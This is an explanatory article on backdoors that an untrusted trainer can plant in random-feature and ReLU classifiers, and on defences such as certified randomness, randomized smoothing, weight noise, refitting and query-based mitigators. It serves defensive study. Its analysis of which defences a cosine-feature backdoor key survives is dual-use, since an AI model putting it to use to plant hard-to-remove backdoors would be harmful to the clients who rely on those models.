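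The proof must therefore also cover where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three options: the client supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers generate them together using a coin-flipping protocol.

In the simplest version of coin flipping, Snoogle chooses a random string and sends the bank a commitment to it, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The bank then sends its own random string, and Snoogle reveals the string it committed to. They combine the two strings bit by bit, and the result is random if either of them was honest. Both sides can then expand it into as many Gaussian numbers as they need.

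Snoogle can prove that it sampled the first layer correctly by publishing a short seed. Anyone can then run a standard generator on the seed and check that the output matches the first layer. This protects the bank from a backdoor even if Snoogle chooses the seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. For a network with 100 inputs and 10,000 features, the chance that any of them produces weights with a working key of the usual accuracy is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, provided the generator's output behaves like true random numbers. Snoogle could still try thousands of seeds and keep one that happens to favour a few borderline applicants.

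| Remedy | What it requires | Who could still plant a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Client supplies the numbers | A good source of randomness at the client, and a trainer who uses it | The client, to the harm of its own customers or a regulator |
| Joint coin flipping | At least one honest participant | All participants acting together |
| Public seed | A generator and a Gaussian sampler that everyone agreed on beforehand, reproducible to the last digit | Whoever designed the generator |

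Random-feature networks are unusually easy to protect in this way. Training leaves the first layer unchanged, so the client can compare it with the certified numbers without any cryptographic proof. If the first layer changes during training, the client needs a proof for the whole computation. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself, but they hope the technology will mature.

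All three remedies assume that the client knows which algorithm the trainer should run. But many clients hire a provider for its expertise and let it choose the algorithm. Snoogle could then recommend a table of feature vectors "optimized for credit data", or its own way of turning a seed into weights. The bank could certify every random number and still receive planted weights, because the agreed algorithm would itself plant them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this setting considerably harder and leave it for future work.

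### Pre-trained classifiers

People who download a pre-trained network are in a similar position because they never specified a training algorithm. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the ReLU construction to such networks, and both need a substitute for the known distribution of honest weights.

Choudhary and colleagues use noisy copies of the original network as their clean reference, and they assume that the original's margins are large enough for the noise to change no prediction. They argue that the noisy copies needn't resemble naturally trained networks, because a sound detector must pass any network that classifies every input the same way a clean network does. But a cautious buyer could reject all networks with unexplained noise in their weights, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

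Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy weights don't occur naturally. Their backdoor instead strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. Detecting it means distinguishing two weight distributions that nobody can write down, which they conjecture is infeasible in practice. They don't derive this conjecture from the hardness results for sparse PCA, which concern a randomly hidden direction in Gaussian data.

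## Disabling the backdoor without detecting it

A bank that can't tell whether its network has a backdoor can treat every network as if it had one. It could average the network's outputs over noisy inputs, perturb the weights or replace part of the network to try to disable the key without losing much accuracy. In a cosine network, averaging over noisy inputs doesn't disable the key at any noise level, but slightly perturbing the first-layer weights does.

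### Averaging over noisy inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues propose randomized smoothing, which the bank applies each time it uses the network. Instead of evaluating the network h at the input x, the bank evaluates it at many points x + t and averages the answers. Here t is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate:

h_σ(x) = E[h(x + t)]

The outputs must lie between −1 and 1, which includes a classifier's two labels. Let f* be the true function that the network is supposed to approximate. The theorem has two parts:

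1. |h_σ(x) − h_σ(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖
2. average |h_σ − f*| ≤ average |h − f*| + 2Lσ√D

The first bound guarantees that the smoothed network gives similar outputs for inputs much closer together than σ. It holds for any network, even one that Snoogle designed maliciously. The second bound limits the loss of accuracy, assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region U and that f* changes by at most L per unit of distance. The first bound doesn't depend on these assumptions. If the bank doubts them, it can measure the smoothed network's accuracy on held-out data.

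Both proofs have flaws. The first uses a false inequality, but its bound is true, and a direct calculation lowers the constant from e√2 ≈ 3.8 to 0.8. The second sets f* to zero outside U but doesn't account for the jump this can create at the edge. Suppose U is a cube of side 1 in 64 dimensions, and h and f* both equal 1 throughout it. Then L = 0, so the theorem implies no loss of accuracy. But with σ = 0.01, about 40% of the noisy points leave the cube, and the average output falls to about 0.6. The second bound holds if f* decreases gradually to zero at the edge.

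The theorem guarantees little for keys as long as the cosine key. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with L = D^(−3/4), in which a network with average error ε can withstand changes of length up to about εD^(1/4)/15. The cosine key has length 2D^(1/(2c)), which is always too long when c = 2. When c = 3 and ε = 0.1, the key is short enough only if D is at least about 10³⁰.

Suppose the network has D = 64 and a key of length 6.3 on ten coordinates. To keep the key from changing the output by more than ¼, σ must be about 20, or 3.2 times the key's length, even with the better constant. The second bound then allows an extra error of 320L. For this to stay below 0.1, inputs where the true function is −1 must be more than 6,000 units from inputs where it is 1. But inputs half a unit apart are already nearly unrelated under the network's kernel, so the network could not learn from data spread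 over such distances.

### Why the cosine key survives smoothing

The key reverses every cosine feature at every point, including the noisy points x + t. The network's answer at x + t + key is therefore the opposite of its answer at x + t, except where the score is very close to zero. Averaging over the noise gives

h_σ(x + key) ≈ −h_σ(x),

so the key flips the smoothed prediction too, whatever σ is.

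This is consistent with the first bound, which only limits the difference between the two outputs. If they are exact opposites, both must be close to zero. With σ = 20, the smoothed output can't exceed about 0.13 in absolute value for any input.

The second bound can't restore the accuracy. If U is much wider than the key, x and x + key are usually both valid inputs with nearly the same true answer. The backdoored network gives them opposite answers, so it is wrong on about half of all inputs. An honest network can't be noticeably better, because the difference would expose the backdoor. If U is narrower than the key, the triggered input may fall outside it, in which case the bank can reject that input with a simple range check, without smoothing.

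The averaged score shows how quickly noise destroys the network. Averaging a single cosine feature over the noise multiplies it by

exp(−2π²σ²‖g‖²),

where ‖g‖² is about D. The table gives estimates for D = 64 and an input with a typical score, if the output weights are independent of the features. The last column uses a result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, explain in their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa. If a share p of the noisy copies votes for the winning label, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.

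| Noise σ | Share of a typical feature that remains | Noisy copies that agree with the original prediction | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 97% | 0.019 |
| 0.03 | 32% | 63% | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 52% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003% | 50% | below 0.0001 |

The guaranteed distance never exceeds 0.02, far less than the key's length of 6.3. At σ = 20, the factor is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and no feasible number of evaluations would reveal the sign of the average. If the score includes a constant term, every applicant gets the same answer.

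Collins and colleagues left smoothing untested, but these calculations predict that it will hardly lower the key's flip rate while the network still works.

Smoothing also ruins the ReLU network, because noise makes inputs longer, which raises the average feature. With D = 10,000 and σ = 2 (the key length in the earlier example), a noisy input has a length of about 200 and an average feature of about 80. The threshold is near 0.4, so the bank would approve everyone.

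Smoothing can help if triggered inputs are rare and the network is accurate on almost all other inputs nearby. The signature-based backdoor is closer to this case, since noise invalidates most signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that a trainer could protect the signatures with error-correcting codes, as long as the noise is much smaller than the change the key holder makes. More generally, a trainer who knows σ can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

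### Noise in the first-layer weights

The cosine key works only if its inner products with the first-layer vectors are precise, so the bank can attack it by adding noise to the weights. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight shifts each inner product with the key by about 2s√d. For d = 10 and s = 0.08, the typical shift is half a turn. The flip rate then falls to 50%, by the estimate used earlier for training the first layer, which is no better than the rate for a random vector.

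The same noise affects ordinary predictions much less, because ordinary inputs are much shorter than the key. For inputs of length 0.35, it shifts the features by only about 0.03 turns and changes about 6% of predictions. The bank can use this defence without any data and without knowing which coordinates the key affects.

This defense requires guessing the key's length. Against a key of length 2, the noise would have to be about 0.25, which would change 17% of predictions.

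The bank can recover the lost accuracy by fitting new output weights to the disturbed features. Honest weights with added Gaussian noise are still Gaussian, with variance 1 + s², so dividing them by √(1 + s²) restores the prescribed distribution. The refitted network should then be as accurate as an honest one, so the bank can add more noise. With s = 0.25, the noise blurs the layers of the original ten-coordinate key so much that even a test with unlimited time would have an advantage below 10⁻¹⁶ in distinguishing 1,200 of the resulting weight vectors from honest ones.

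Adding noise to the weights doesn't disable the ReLU backdoor, which relies on extra variance θ along the key. If the noise has variance s², it only reduces θ by a factor of 1 + s² after the bank rescales the weights.

A bank that refits the output layer anyway may as well replace the first layer with a new one drawn at random. This removes any backdoor in the first layer, provided the bank trusts its own random numbers or has certified ones. It takes the same data as refitting after adding noise to the weights, and almost the same computation. With 6,000 examples and 1,200 features, a least-squares fit needs roughly ten billion arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

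If the bank has no labelled examples, it could use the delivered network to label ordinary inputs and fit the fresh features to those labels. The copy would learn the old network's mistakes on those inputs, but the key should not work on it, because its first-layer weights do not cluster at half-integers along the key's direction.

| Defence | Data needed | Flip rate of the cosine key afterwards | Main cost |
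|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over noisy inputs | None | Unchanged while the network still works | Many evaluations per prediction |
| Weight noise, s = 0.08 | None | About 50% | About 6% of predictions change |
| Weight noise and refitting | Examples, labelled by people or by the old network | About 50% | Fitting the output layer |
| Fresh features and refitting | The same | About 50% | The same, which is nearly the whole of training |

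A flip rate of 50% still gives a customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service an even chance of approval. Breaking the key also doesn't make the network robust, because an attacker can still use gradient steps to find inputs that change its decision.

### Removal that is cheaper than retraining

Drawing fresh features is practical because random-feature networks take little compute to train. When a model takes a lot of compute to train, the client wants a repair that takes much less than retraining. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) define what such a repair should achieve and prove that it is possible for some kinds of data.

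Their repair procedure, a mitigator, can query the delivered model f and draw labelled examples from the true data source. A *global* mitigator returns a whole clean model. A *local* one takes a single input and returns only the label for that input, which can be much cheaper. A mitigator is secure for a family of data sources if each source has an ideal distribution of clean models, chosen without reference to f, such that for every f with average error at most ε₀:

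- the mitigator's output has essentially the ideal distribution;
- its average error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

This idea is called canonicalization. All sufficiently accurate models lead to practically the same output, so it doesn't matter which of them Snoogle delivers. The client can check f's accuracy with about 1/ε₀² examples. The remaining assumptions concern the true data, which Snoogle doesn't control.

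"Essentially" has two meanings in these results. In the strict sense, the total variation distance between the two distributions is negligible. For models that predict a number, a weaker sense only requires each answer to be within δ of the ideal answer, except with negligible probability.

The local mitigators use a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator is wrong on a few unknown sums. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number r, adds x + r and y − r, and repeats this with other values of r. The most common answer is very probably correct, since each attempt replaces the original sum with a random one.

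For a true function that is close to linear on a bounded convex region, the mitigator does the following:

1. Draw a random line through the input x*, and two points on it, such that each point taken alone is uniformly distributed over the region.
2. Query f at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers to x*.
3. Repeat this and take the median.

Snoogle could defeat smoothing by corrupting f at x* and everywhere near it. But it can't corrupt most of the region without making f visibly inaccurate, and the queries fall on uniformly random points.

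| True function close to | Mitigator | Queries and examples | Accuracy required of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Local | The number of queries doesn't depend on D, and it needs no examples | 20D times finer than the accuracy of the answer |
| A polynomial of degree q | Local | About q times as many queries, and no examples | Finer by a factor of order (Dq²)^q |
| A Fourier-heavy function of D bits | Global | Polynomially many queries and some examples | Mean squared error below (τ/6)² |

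A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of products of ±1 bits in which every non-zero coefficient has magnitude at least τ. The mitigator queries f to find which products matter, then estimates their coefficients from its own examples. Decision trees of depth log₂ D are Fourier-heavy. The mitigator handles them in polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time from examples alone.

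The accuracy requirements are strict. With D = 64, a linear mitigator needs a model correct to within 0.00008 on most inputs to give answers correct to within 0.1. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 bits, the delivered classifier may be wrong on at most one input in about 147,000, but the classifier that Collins and colleagues built was wrong on nearly a third.

All these results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some restriction of this kind is necessary. If the mitigator must work for every input distribution, or if the labels have no structure at all, querying f is barely more efficient than learning from examples.

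### Whether this covers random-feature networks

The mitigators only query the model, so they can be applied to a cosine network as well as to any other, but their conditions suit such networks poorly. A cosine network can learn a linear function only on a region that is small compared with the key. A triggered input then usually lies outside that region, where the mitigator's guarantee doesn't apply and a range check would catch the input. A bank that knew the true function was linear could also fit a linear model to somewhat more than 64 examples instead of using the network.

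The result for bits has the same problem. Two different strings of ±1 bits are at least 2 apart, and at that distance the kernel is below 10⁻³⁴, so the network cannot generalize from one string to another. If the bank scales the bits down until the network can generalize, adding the key no longer produces a valid string of bits.

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend these mitigators to random-feature networks. Choudhary and colleagues cite this line of research when they urge the field to work on neutralizing backdoors without detecting them. Alam and Saalmann list open questions from Vafa's lecture, including what structure the data must have and whether smoothing can be combined with the newer method.

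In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study defenders who do extra computation after seeing the input, as a local mitigator does. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct generative tasks on which such a defender withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Their result concerns adversarial inputs in general and gives no procedure for removing a backdoor.

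*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) instead considers a defender who must flag triggered inputs as they arrive. A bank with a cosine network can often do this with a range check.
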